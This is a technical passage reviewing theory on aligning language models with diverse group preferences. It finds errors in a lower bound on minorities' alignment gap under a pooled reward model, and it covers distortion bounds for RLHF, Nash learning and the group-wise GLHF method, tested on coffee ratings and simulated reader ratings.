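*SharedRep-RLHF* notes that linear rewards are a common assumption in this area. The assumption is realistic if the features come from a frozen language model. But when developers train all the layers of a reward model, the features change too, so there is no fixed $\psi$ and the distance between two sets of weights has no clear meaning.

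The theorem assumes unlimited data, so neither the pooled reward nor the group's own reward has estimation error. It compares the shared policy with the policy a group would get from a perfectly known reward. A small group with few labels can't know its reward perfectly, so the theorem leaves out a large part of the practical problem for such a group. *SharedRep-RLHF* also points out that the framework has no statistical guarantees.

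The proof also needs a single Bradley-Terry model that can represent the mixture of all the groups' preferences. For three or more responses, such a model generally doesn't exist. Without one, a group's distance to the mixture no longer equals its distance to the pooled model.

The probability floor is the least realistic assumption. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{450}$ responses of 100 tokens. Their probabilities add up to at most one, so the least likely response has a probability of at most $10^{-450}$.

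### Errors in the algebra

Checking the December 2024 proof line by line reveals further errors in the steps from rewards to the alignment gap. Each error can make the printed bound larger than those steps justify.

| Step | In the proof | Correct version | Effect on the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concavity of the objective | Constant of 1 | Constant of β | Too large by a factor of 1/β when β is below 1 |
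| Probabilities to log-probabilities | Divides by $L_\pi$ | Divides by $L_\pi^2$ | Too large by a factor of $L_\pi$ |
| Log-probabilities to rewards | Leaves out $\log Z$ | Compares rewards up to a constant | Can count differences that don't affect the policy |
| Inserting Lemma 1 | $\epsilon(1-\eta)$ | $\epsilon^2(1-\eta)^2$ | Too large by a factor of $1/(\epsilon(1-\eta))$ |

The missing square is the easiest error to see. The proof substitutes the minimum from Lemma 1 into a bound that contains $\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\|^2$. It squares the $4D$ in the denominator to get $16D^2$ but doesn't square the numerator. Since $\epsilon(1-\eta)$ is below one, squaring it would have made the bound smaller.

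The normalising term $\log Z$ matters because adding a constant to every reward does not change the policy. Two rewards that differ only by a constant can be far apart by the proof's measure, even though the gap between their policies is zero. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) avoids this problem in its upper bound on the same kind of gap by using errors in the difference between two responses' rewards, where any constant cancels.

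Prompts cause a similar problem. The alignment gap is an average over prompts, but $\Psi$ has a row for every prompt-response pair. If 2,000 prompts posed the same choice, $\lambda_\psi$ and the bound would be 2,000 times as large as for one prompt, while the average gap would be unchanged.

These errors can make the theorem false even for a single prompt. Suppose response A has one feature with value 1 and response B has the same feature with value 0, so that $D$ and $\lambda_\psi$ are both 1. The starting model writes both responses equally often, and β is 1. The majority, 80% of annotators, prefers A with probability 0.501, and the minority prefers it with probability 0.499. The printed bound for the minority is about 0.000012, but its exact gap is 0.000005. The missing square is the main cause, because it inflates the bound 625-fold.

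With the four corrections in the table, the same steps give, for one prompt,

$$F_u(\pi_u^*) - F_u(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{\tilde\lambda_\psi\,\epsilon^2\,(1-\eta(u))^2}{32\,L_\pi^2\,\beta\,D^2}$$

where $\tilde\lambda_\psi$ is the smallest eigenvalue after subtracting the average feature vector from each row. The KL weight now appears as $1/\beta$ instead of $1/\beta^2$. The constant is 32 instead of 64 because the proof also halves the bound at one point for no stated reason, which is harmless.

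Two other papers support this corrected form. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) bounds the gap from above by an average squared reward error divided by β. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) starts from the identity that equates the gap with β times a KL divergence, and shows that with linear features, the gap lies between two multiples of a weighted squared distance between the weights. A squared lower bound is therefore to be expected, and a bound without the square can't hold for groups that nearly agree.

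### The bound and the true gap in the 80/20 example

The 80/20 example allows an exact comparison. Keep the same features and β = 1, and let the groups prefer A with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The minority's best policy writes A 10% of the time, which is the lowest probability that either policy gives to any response, so the floor is 0.1 and $L_\pi$ is 10. The printed bound is

$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 \times 0.8}{64 \times 10 \times 1 \times 1} = 0.001$$

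and the minority's exact gap is 1.16. The printed inequality holds here, but only because the bound is so low. The corrected bound is lower still, at about 0.00006.

Most of the slack comes from Lemma 1. The pooled reward and the minority's own reward differ by 3.2 points, but the lemma guarantees a difference of at least only 0.16, which is 20 times smaller. Squaring raises that factor to about 400. Part of the slack is avoidable. The proof limits how quickly a preference can change by bounding the slope of the logistic function by 2, but the slope never exceeds 1/4. Using 1/4 would make the lemma eight times stronger and raise the corrected bound 64-fold, to 0.004.

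The bound is so weak because it is derived through rewards. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, a KL divergence is at least half the square of the summed absolute differences between two distributions. Here the policies differ by 0.64 on each response, so the gap is at least $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.64 + 0.64)^2 = 0.82$, about 70% of the true value. The calculation is this simple only because, at β = 1 and with a starting model that favours neither response, the policies reproduce the preferences themselves. But it shows that the gap is not inherently hard to bound. The upper bound from *When Greedy Sampling Explores* is also much closer to the true value, at 5.3.

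The printed bound also underestimates the ratio between the two groups' gaps. With two groups, the theorem applies to the majority as well, with $1-\eta$ equal to 0.2, so the bound for the minority is four times the bound for the majority. The exact gaps are 1.16 for the minority and 0.10 for the majority, which differ by a factor of 11. The corrected bound gives a factor of 16, which is closer.

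### Small KL weights

The guaranteed loss does not grow in proportion to the theorem's factor of $1/\beta^2$ as the KL weight β falls, because the floor also depends on β. At a lower β, each policy concentrates more on one response and the probability of the other shrinks exponentially, which lowers the floor. If the floor stayed at 0.1, the bound in the example would reach 10 points at β = 0.01, which is impossible because only 2.20 points of the minority's reward separate the two responses.

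| KL weight β | Lowest probability | Printed bound | Minority's exact gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.00004 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.0005 | 1.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.0000000003 | 0.0000000003 | 2.20 |

The bound is highest when β is close to 1, so the comparison at β = 1 was about as favourable to the theorem as this example allows. At β = 0.1, where the minority loses almost as much as it can, the bound is almost zero. The theorem therefore gives the least information about the small KL weights that developers typically use.

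*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect of β more accurately. It compares a model tuned on the true reward with one tuned on an imperfect substitute, and finds that the difference in reward gained grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β. For a minority, the true reward is its own and the substitute is the pooled reward. In the 80/20 example the difference has to level off at 2.20 points, but the last column of the table shows the same direction of change.

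### The shape of the bound and the measured results

The theorem also predicts how a group's loss depends on its share, through the factor $1-\eta$. This factor is 0.50 when two groups are equal in size, 0.67 for a group outnumbered 2:1, 0.86 at 6:1 and 0.91 at 10:1. About 40% of the increase from 1:1 to 10:1 comes between 1:1 and 2:1, but in the chatbot experiment that first step accounted for about three quarters of the fall in the minority's accuracy.

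This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy depends only on which response the reward model scores higher. If two groups prefer A with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the pooled margin is 0 when the ratio of the first group to the second is 1:1, 0.55 at 2:1 and 1.57 at 10:1. The reward keeps moving further from the minority's preference, but once A scores higher, the minority's accuracy on this pair can't fall any further.

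The exact gap can follow either pattern, depending on the KL weight. The table uses the same two groups and changes only their shares.

| Mix | Printed bound, β = 1 | Minority's exact gap, β = 1 | Minority's exact gap, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.0006 | 0.51 | 1.03 |
| 2:1 | 0.0008 | 0.84 | 2.19 |
| 6:1 | 0.0011 | 1.31 | 2.20 |
| 10:1 | 0.0011 | 1.46 | 2.20 |

At β = 1 the gap grows gradually, as the theorem suggests. At β = 0.1 nearly all of the increase comes between 1:1 and 2:1, because tuning then magnifies even a small lead. A smooth dependence on $1-\eta$ is therefore a poor guide to the gap at the KL weights developers use, where a minority of one third can be almost as badly off as a minority of one tenth.

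The minority's average win rate also fell most between 1:1 and 2:1, but the test had too few prompts to show whether the drop was sudden or gradual.

### What is impossible

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude from the theorem that a single reward model can't align a language model with diverse preferences. This is true in a narrow sense, and the proof doesn't need the constants in the bound. A group's gap is β times the KL divergence between the shared policy and the group's best policy, so it is zero only if the two policies are identical. A shared policy therefore can't have zero gap for two groups whose best policies differ.

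The lower bound applies to any shared policy, including one from max-min tuning, so a positive gap doesn't show that the single reward model caused it. In the 80/20 example, the case against pooling depends on the 0.65 points that the minority loses through aggregation. A bound of 0.001 can't distinguish that loss from the 0.51-point loss that would occur even with an equal compromise.

A group can also have a positive gap without getting responses it dislikes. Suppose the minority is indifferent between A and B, while the majority prefers A with probability 0.9. The pooled labels favour A 82% of the time, and at β = 1 the shared policy writes A at the same rate. The minority's expected reward is the same as under its own best policy, so its gap of 0.22 comes entirely from the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The film-review experiment has this structure, because the group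 that wanted short reviews didn't care how positive they were. Under the theorem, that group could have a positive gap even if every review were as short as it wanted.

Anonymous labels do not provide enough information to rank responses by average reward, a result that Shirali and colleagues extend to any continuous model of how people choose. Recording who gave each label can help to supply the missing information. The alignment gap comes instead from a conflict between groups, which remains even if the developer knows every group's reward exactly. Only a policy that can respond differently to different groups avoids the gap.

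### Why the experiments don't test the bound

Chakraborty and colleagues present their experiments as evidence of the impossibility result. The results agree with the direction of the theorem, since minorities fared worse as their share fell. But the researchers measured accuracy, gold rewards and win rates against the starting model, none of which is the alignment gap. They also don't report the probability floor or the smallest eigenvalue of the features, which are needed to calculate the bound. Even with those values, almost any experimental result would have been consistent with the bound, because it is so close to zero and the gap can't be negative.

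A better test would estimate a group's loss directly. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove an exact formula for how a model's average reward changes when it is tuned on one reward and judged by another. With the pooled reward $r$ and the minority's own reward $r_u$, it becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_u] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_u] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(r_u,\; \frac{e^{r/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta}]}\right)$$

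The right side depends only on the starting model, so a researcher can estimate the covariance before any tuning by drawing responses from that model and scoring each one with both rewards. If the covariance is negative, exact tuning will give the minority a lower reward than the untuned model does.

In the 80/20 example at β = 1, the minority's expected reward falls by 0.53 points. Replacing $r$ with $r_u$ in the formula shows that a policy tuned for the minority alone would have raised that reward by 0.88 points, so the minority loses 1.41 points by sharing a reward model. For constructed groups, whose gold rewards the experimenter knows, repeating this calculation at several group shares would show how large the loss is and how it grows. At small β the estimate needs many more samples, because a few responses with high pooled rewards dominate the average.

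## Bounds on lost welfare for the population and for each group

The alignment gap compares a group's result with the policy that would suit that group best. *Distortion* uses an easier standard, the best single policy for everyone, and averages utility over all the people it serves. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define it as

$$\text{distortion} = \frac{\max_{\pi} U(\pi)}{U(\hat\pi)}$$

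where $U$ is the population's average utility and $\hat\pi$ is the policy that a method learns. The maximum covers every policy within a fixed KL divergence of the starting model. A distortion of one is perfect, and a distortion of two means that people get half the utility they could have had. A method's distortion is its worst value over all possible populations.

Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person prefers response A to response B with probability

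$$\sigma\big(\kappa\,(u(A) - u(B))\big)$$

where the choice sharpness κ measures how reliably choices follow utilities. At κ = 4, someone comparing the best possible response with the worst picks the best one 98% of the time.

A policy can have a distortion of one and still serve one group very badly. In the 80/20 example, suppose everyone values their preferred response at 1 and the other at 0, which makes κ about 2.20. If there is no limit on how far tuning can move the model, the best single policy always writes A and has an average utility of 0.8. Pooled training with a small KL weight produces almost the same policy, so its distortion is about one, but the minority's utility is about zero.

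Distortion does measure a loss when the minority has more at stake. Dividing the utilities in the Pell Grant example by 20 puts them on the right scale. Mentioning the grant is then worth 1 to the 20% who need it and nothing to the others, while leaving it out is worth 0.05 to the other 80%. The average utility is 0.20 for mentioning the grant and 0.04 for leaving it out, so a chatbot that always leaves it out has a distortion of 5.

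### What one comparison per person hides

Every method has some distortion if each person supplies only one comparison, even with unlimited people. Gölz and colleagues prove this by constructing a population whose labels contain no information about which response is best. A small minority values one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the majority values the special response at 0 and every other response at a small amount.

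At κ = 4, let that small amount be 0.1 and let the minority be 17% of the population. Minority members pick the special response in 98% of comparisons. Majority members care so little that they still pick it in 40%. In the pooled labels it wins

$$0.17 \times 0.98 + 0.83 \times 0.40 = 50\%$$

of its comparisons. The other responses also win half of theirs, because nobody has a preference among them. Every label is effectively a coin toss, so a method can only guess which response is special, and with many responses it will almost always guess wrong. The special response has an average utility of 0.17 and each of the others 0.083, a ratio of 2.05.

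As the majority's stake shrinks towards zero, and the minority shrinks with it to keep the labels balanced, the ratio approaches

$$D(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\kappa}+1}{e^{\kappa}-1}$$

which is 2.07 at κ = 4. The formula compares two slopes of the logistic curve. A very small difference in utility changes the choice probability by κ/4 per unit of utility. The largest possible difference, 1, changes it by only $\sigma(\kappa) - \tfrac12$. At κ = 4 these are 1.00 and 0.48, so a mild preference can have about twice as much influence on the labels per unit of utility as a strong one. If choice probabilities rose in a straight line with utility, counting votes would be enough to find the response with the highest average.

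Less reliable choices therefore reveal more about intensity. $D$ is only 1.08 at κ = 1, where people pick the best response over the worst 73% of the time. It is 2.34 when they do so 99% of the time, and it grows without limit as choices become perfectly reliable.

Several labels from the same person can provide information that single labels don't. In the example, if people choose independently each time, 30% of those who compare the special response with two others will pick it both times, compared with 25% for any other response. But ordinary pooled training doesn't use such patterns. Gölz and colleagues extend the lower bound to several comparisons per person for any method, including RLHF, that seldom picks a response that loses to every alternative.

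### A policy that no other policy beats

*Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF) has the lowest distortion that the bound allows. It uses the labels to estimate how often each response beats each other response, without reward scores, and then finds a policy that no other permitted policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy always exists because it is the Nash equilibrium of a symmetric game in which two players each choose a policy and the winner is the one whose response people prefer.

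The proof is short. Gölz and colleagues bound the curved choice probability by straight lines with the two slopes above. Averaged over people, this gives

$$p(A \succ B) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{\kappa}{4}\,U(A) - \big(\sigma(\kappa)-\tfrac12\big)\,U(B)$$

Now let A come from the Nash policy and B from the policy $\pi^*$ with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half of these comparisons, so the left side is at least zero, and therefore

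$$\frac{U(\pi^*)}{U(\pi_{\text{Nash}})} \;\le\; \frac{\kappa/4}{\sigma(\kappa)-\frac12} = D(\kappa)$$

This holds for every starting model, every limit on KL divergence and every way of choosing which responses to compare, as long as each pair has some chance of being compared.

The guarantee covers the worst case, so on some populations a Nash policy does no better than a pooled reward model. With only two responses and no limit on tuning, it always writes the one that wins more comparisons. In the Pell Grant example, 58% of the labels favour leaving the grant out, so the Nash policy always leaves it out too. Its distortion is 5, within the guarantee of 10 for that example's κ of 20.

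### Pooled rewards and the choice of pairs

RLHF and DPO have weaker guarantees. With no limit on KL divergence, both put all the probability on the response with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion is then at most $D(\kappa)^2$. They also construct populations on which it is always higher than $D(\kappa)$ and approaches κ, twice the Nash policy's figure, when κ is large. Evaluating their formulas at κ = 4 gives these worst-case figures:

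| Method | No limit on KL divergence | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least 2.07 | At least 2.07 |
| Nash learning | 2.07 | 2.07 |
| RLHF or DPO | Between 2.68 and 4.30 | Can grow exponentially with κ |

The exponential growth occurs when annotators compare responses that the starting model hardly ever writes. Suppose there are three kinds of response, A, B and C. Almost everyone values C at 1, A at 1/κ and B at 0, but a tiny minority values B at 1 and both A and C at 0. C appears in nearly every comparison, but the starting model almost never writes it, and the limit on KL divergence keeps it rare after tuning. This effectively leaves the policy a choice between A and B.

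At κ = 10, the minority in this construction is about one person in 2,200. B wins 0.050% of its comparisons against C and A wins 0.035%, because the majority rejects both almost every time and the minority's few votes determine which wins more often. A reward model trained on the pooled data therefore scores B above A. If annotators compared the two directly, 73% of the majority would choose A, but the data contain hardly any such comparisons. Tuning produces B, which is better for the minority but worse for almost everyone else, with an average utility 220 times lower than A's.

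Such a large loss requires very reliable choices, since the same construction gives a ratio of only 1.4 at κ = 4. Gölz and colleagues also show that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit at any κ if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. They raise this as a concern about LMArena, which fits one Bradley-Terry model to all its votes and adaptively oversamples new and highly ranked models.

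*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) later traced the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses in the comparisons and those the starting model writes. It analysed RLHF with *reward clipping*, which cuts off extreme fitted rewards before tuning. In a representative case, distortion grows roughly in proportion to κ times the mismatch, measured as the largest log ratio between how often a response appears in the comparisons and how often the starting model writes it. If the two distributions are the same, distortion is at most a constant times κ, which is the same growth rate as the Nash policy's guarantee, although the constant may be larger.

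A developer can keep the mismatch small by having annotators compare responses from the model to be tuned. Reusing a public dataset makes this harder. For example, PRISM's responses came from 21 models, and a model tuned on them might rarely write anything similar.

### A guarantee for each group

Brodkey and colleagues apply the same idea to groups. Group $k$'s distortion is

$$\frac{\max_{\pi} U_k(\pi)}{U_k(\hat\pi)}$$

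where $U_k$ averages over the group's members only and the maximum is the best single policy for that group. In the 80/20 example, always writing A has a distortion of one for the population but an infinite distortion for the minority.

Their two-type example, with equally common types who want opposite responses, distinguishes this loss from the one Gölz and colleagues study. Every fixed policy in the example has an average utility of ½, and so a population distortion of one. A policy that writes one type's favourite with probability $q$ has distortions of $1/q$ and $1/(1-q)$ for the two types, and the larger of these is at least 2. As long as everyone gets the same policy, neither a better reward model nor perfect knowledge of everyone's utilities could bring it below 2. A policy that knows each user's type raises the average utility to 1, so its population distortion is ½. The distortion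 can fall below one because the policy is still compared with the best *fixed* policy.

Brodkey and colleagues therefore let the policy depend on the user's groups. If the groups don't overlap, one can run Nash learning separately on each. But a person can be a woman, a parent and over 45. Ten overlapping groups produce up to 1,024 combinations, many of them with too few members to learn from.

Their method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), instead keeps one distribution over responses for each group. Each user gets a weighted mixture of the distributions for the groups they belong to. After each comparison, the method shifts those groups' distributions towards the chosen response and adjusts their weights according to how well each did against the mixture. The final policy averages the mixtures from all training rounds.

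With enough data, every group's distortion is at most $D(\kappa)$, the same factor that Nash learning achieves for the population. Brodkey and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a lower factor in general, because group membership might be unrelated to what people want. The robust training of Ramesh and colleagues instead lowers the largest training loss of any group, so a group whose loss is below the largest may still be far from its own best result.

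The bound is much tighter for a group whose members agree. Let $R_k$ be the average utility that members lose by getting the group's best single policy instead of their personal favourites. With unlimited data, the group loses at most

$$\big(D(\kappa) - 1\big)\,R_k$$

compared with that best policy. Suppose the favourites average 0.65 and the best single policy 0.60. At κ = 4 the group loses at most 0.054, so its distortion is no higher than 1.10. If nearly all the members share a favourite, and the limit on KL divergence allows the policy to write it every time, the distortion approaches one. Useful groups are therefore ones whose members want the same response.

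The guarantee for each group does not automatically extend to the population. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of user, who all want A. One group contains the first and second kinds, and the other contains the second and third. If only the second kind gets A, half of each group is satisfied, so both groups have a distortion of 2. But only a third of the population is satisfied, so its distortion is 3. The population's distortion is higher because the satisfied users count in both groups. Adding a group that contains everyone extends the guarantee to the population.

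The amount of data needed depends on how many of a group's members supply comparisons. Reaching the same error for a group that makes up 1% of the users requires a training set about 100 times as large as for the whole population. The number of groups matters much less, because it enters the error bound only through a logarithm.

### Coffee ratings

Measuring distortion requires knowing how much people value each response, which preference labels don't record. Brodkey and colleagues therefore used ratings from the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which 3,744 people rated four coffees from 1 to 5. They rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and treated them as utilities. They set aside 375 people to help choose the groups and used the other 3,369 for training and testing.

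Each person in the training data supplied one simulated comparison, in which the higher-rated coffee won. A policy was a set of probabilities for serving each of the four coffees, and the starting policy served them equally often. Under the limit on KL divergence, a policy could serve any one coffee at most about 73% of the time.

The groups were everyone, people aged 45 and over (483), women (759), people who rated their own coffee expertise as low (815), people with children (767) and people who worked from home (1,424). The researchers repeatedly trained on nine tenths of the people, tested on the rest, and recorded the highest distortion of any group in each test.

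| Policy | Knows the user's groups? | Average worst-group distortion |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | Yes | 1.08 |
| GLHF with one group for everyone | No | 1.25 |
| Nash learning | No | 1.28 |
| All coffees equally often, no training | No | 1.12 |

The Nash policy was almost perfect for the population, with a distortion of 1.005, but the worst-served group typically got about 78% of the welfare that its own best policy would have given it. Serving coffees at random gave the worst-served group about 89%. Training on everyone's comparisons raised average welfare but left several groups worse off than no training.

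The two versions of GLHF give the clearest comparison because they use the same learning procedure and only one is given the user's groups. They differed by 0.17 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.22). GLHF had the lowest estimated distortion in all six groups, including the group containing everyone, so helping the smaller groups did not make the population as a whole worse off.

Brodkey and colleagues also varied how far the learned policies could move from equal serving. With more freedom, the Nash policy served the population better but did worse for older people, women and people with low expertise. These groups' preferences between pairs of coffees had tended to oppose the population's. GLHF's worst-group distortion fell from 1.11 to 1.07 as its policy gained freedom.

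### Ratings from simulated readers

The second study used six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" Four were correct but differed in style and technical detail, and two were wrong. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and, as each one, rated every answer from 1 to 10 a total of 104 times. The personas combined two levels each of age, education, technical background and preferred writing style. The researchers combined one rating of each answer into a simulated reader, and analyzed 1,497 of these readers.

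The average worst-group distortion was 1.07 for GLHF, 1.35 for its version with a single group, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for choosing answers at random. Random choice did much worse here because a third of its answers were wrong and hardly any simulated reader wanted those, whereas every option in the coffee study had supporters. Some training is better than none when the options differ in quality as well as taste, but the shared policies still left one group with welfare well below the best it could have had.

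A model generated the ratings by following instructions to imitate particular kinds of people, and the same instructions defined the groups, so group membership may predict preferences much better here than it would among real readers.

### Measured distortion and the guarantee

The main results in both studies assume that people always choose the option they rated higher. This corresponds to infinite κ, where the theory gives no guarantee. Brodkey and colleagues also simulated noisier choices. At κ = 4, the guarantee is about 2.07, and GLHF's measured worst-group distortion was 1.09 for coffee and 1.06 for the answers. The Nash policy's was 1.27 and 1.32. These values are also well below 2.07, but the Nash policy's guarantee applies only to the population as a whole, not to each group.

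The bound describes the worst possible population with unlimited data, and real tastes in coffee are unlikely to resemble that population, so these low figures do not confirm the bound. At lower κ, the measured values are higher than the limiting guarantee. The table gives results for GLHF with pairs chosen at random. GLHF is slightly more accurate when the current policy helps to choose them.

| Choice sharpness κ | Limiting guarantee | Coffee | Answers |
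|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.13 | 1.53 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| Infinite | None | 1.09 | 1.10 |

At κ = 0.5, people pick the best option over the worst only 62% of the time. Enough of these comparisons would reveal average utility almost exactly, but the coffee data had only about 3,000, which was too few, so GLHF did no better on coffee than equal serving.

Brodkey and colleagues provide an error term for limited data, but it is too large to be informative here. For people aged 45 and over, it is about 2.6 at 95% confidence, on a scale where the largest possible error is 1. The experiments therefore show that GLHF can work well with far less data than the theory requires, an amount neither study comes close to.

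The measured distortions also depend on how the studies convert ratings into utilities. Both studies give the lowest rating a utility of zero. If a group could average 0.60 but gets 0.47, its distortion is 1.28. If the lowest rating were worth 0.5 instead, and every other utility also rose by 0.5, the averages would be 1.10 and 0.97 and the distortion would be 1.13. The studies also assume that a one-point difference in rating means the same to everyone.

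Choosing among four coffees or six fixed answers is much simpler than writing a response to any prompt. The researchers picked the groups partly because their preferences differed from the population's, so the results provide little evidence of how often such conflicts occur. They had also explored the coffee data before setting aside the sample for choosing groups. Recording the highest distortion in each test inflates all the worst-group figures somewhat, since a test set contained only about 48 people aged 45 and over.

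Neither study fitted a reward model, so the harm from RLHF itself has not been measured on this scale. Like the Nash policy, a policy tuned on a pooled reward would treat every user alike and face the same conflict between groups. It might do better or worse than the Nash policy for a particular group, because the two methods can favour different options when there are more than two. The harm could be measured for this dataset by fitting a reward model to the same coffee comparisons and tuning a policy on it. The ratings needed to score that policy are already public.
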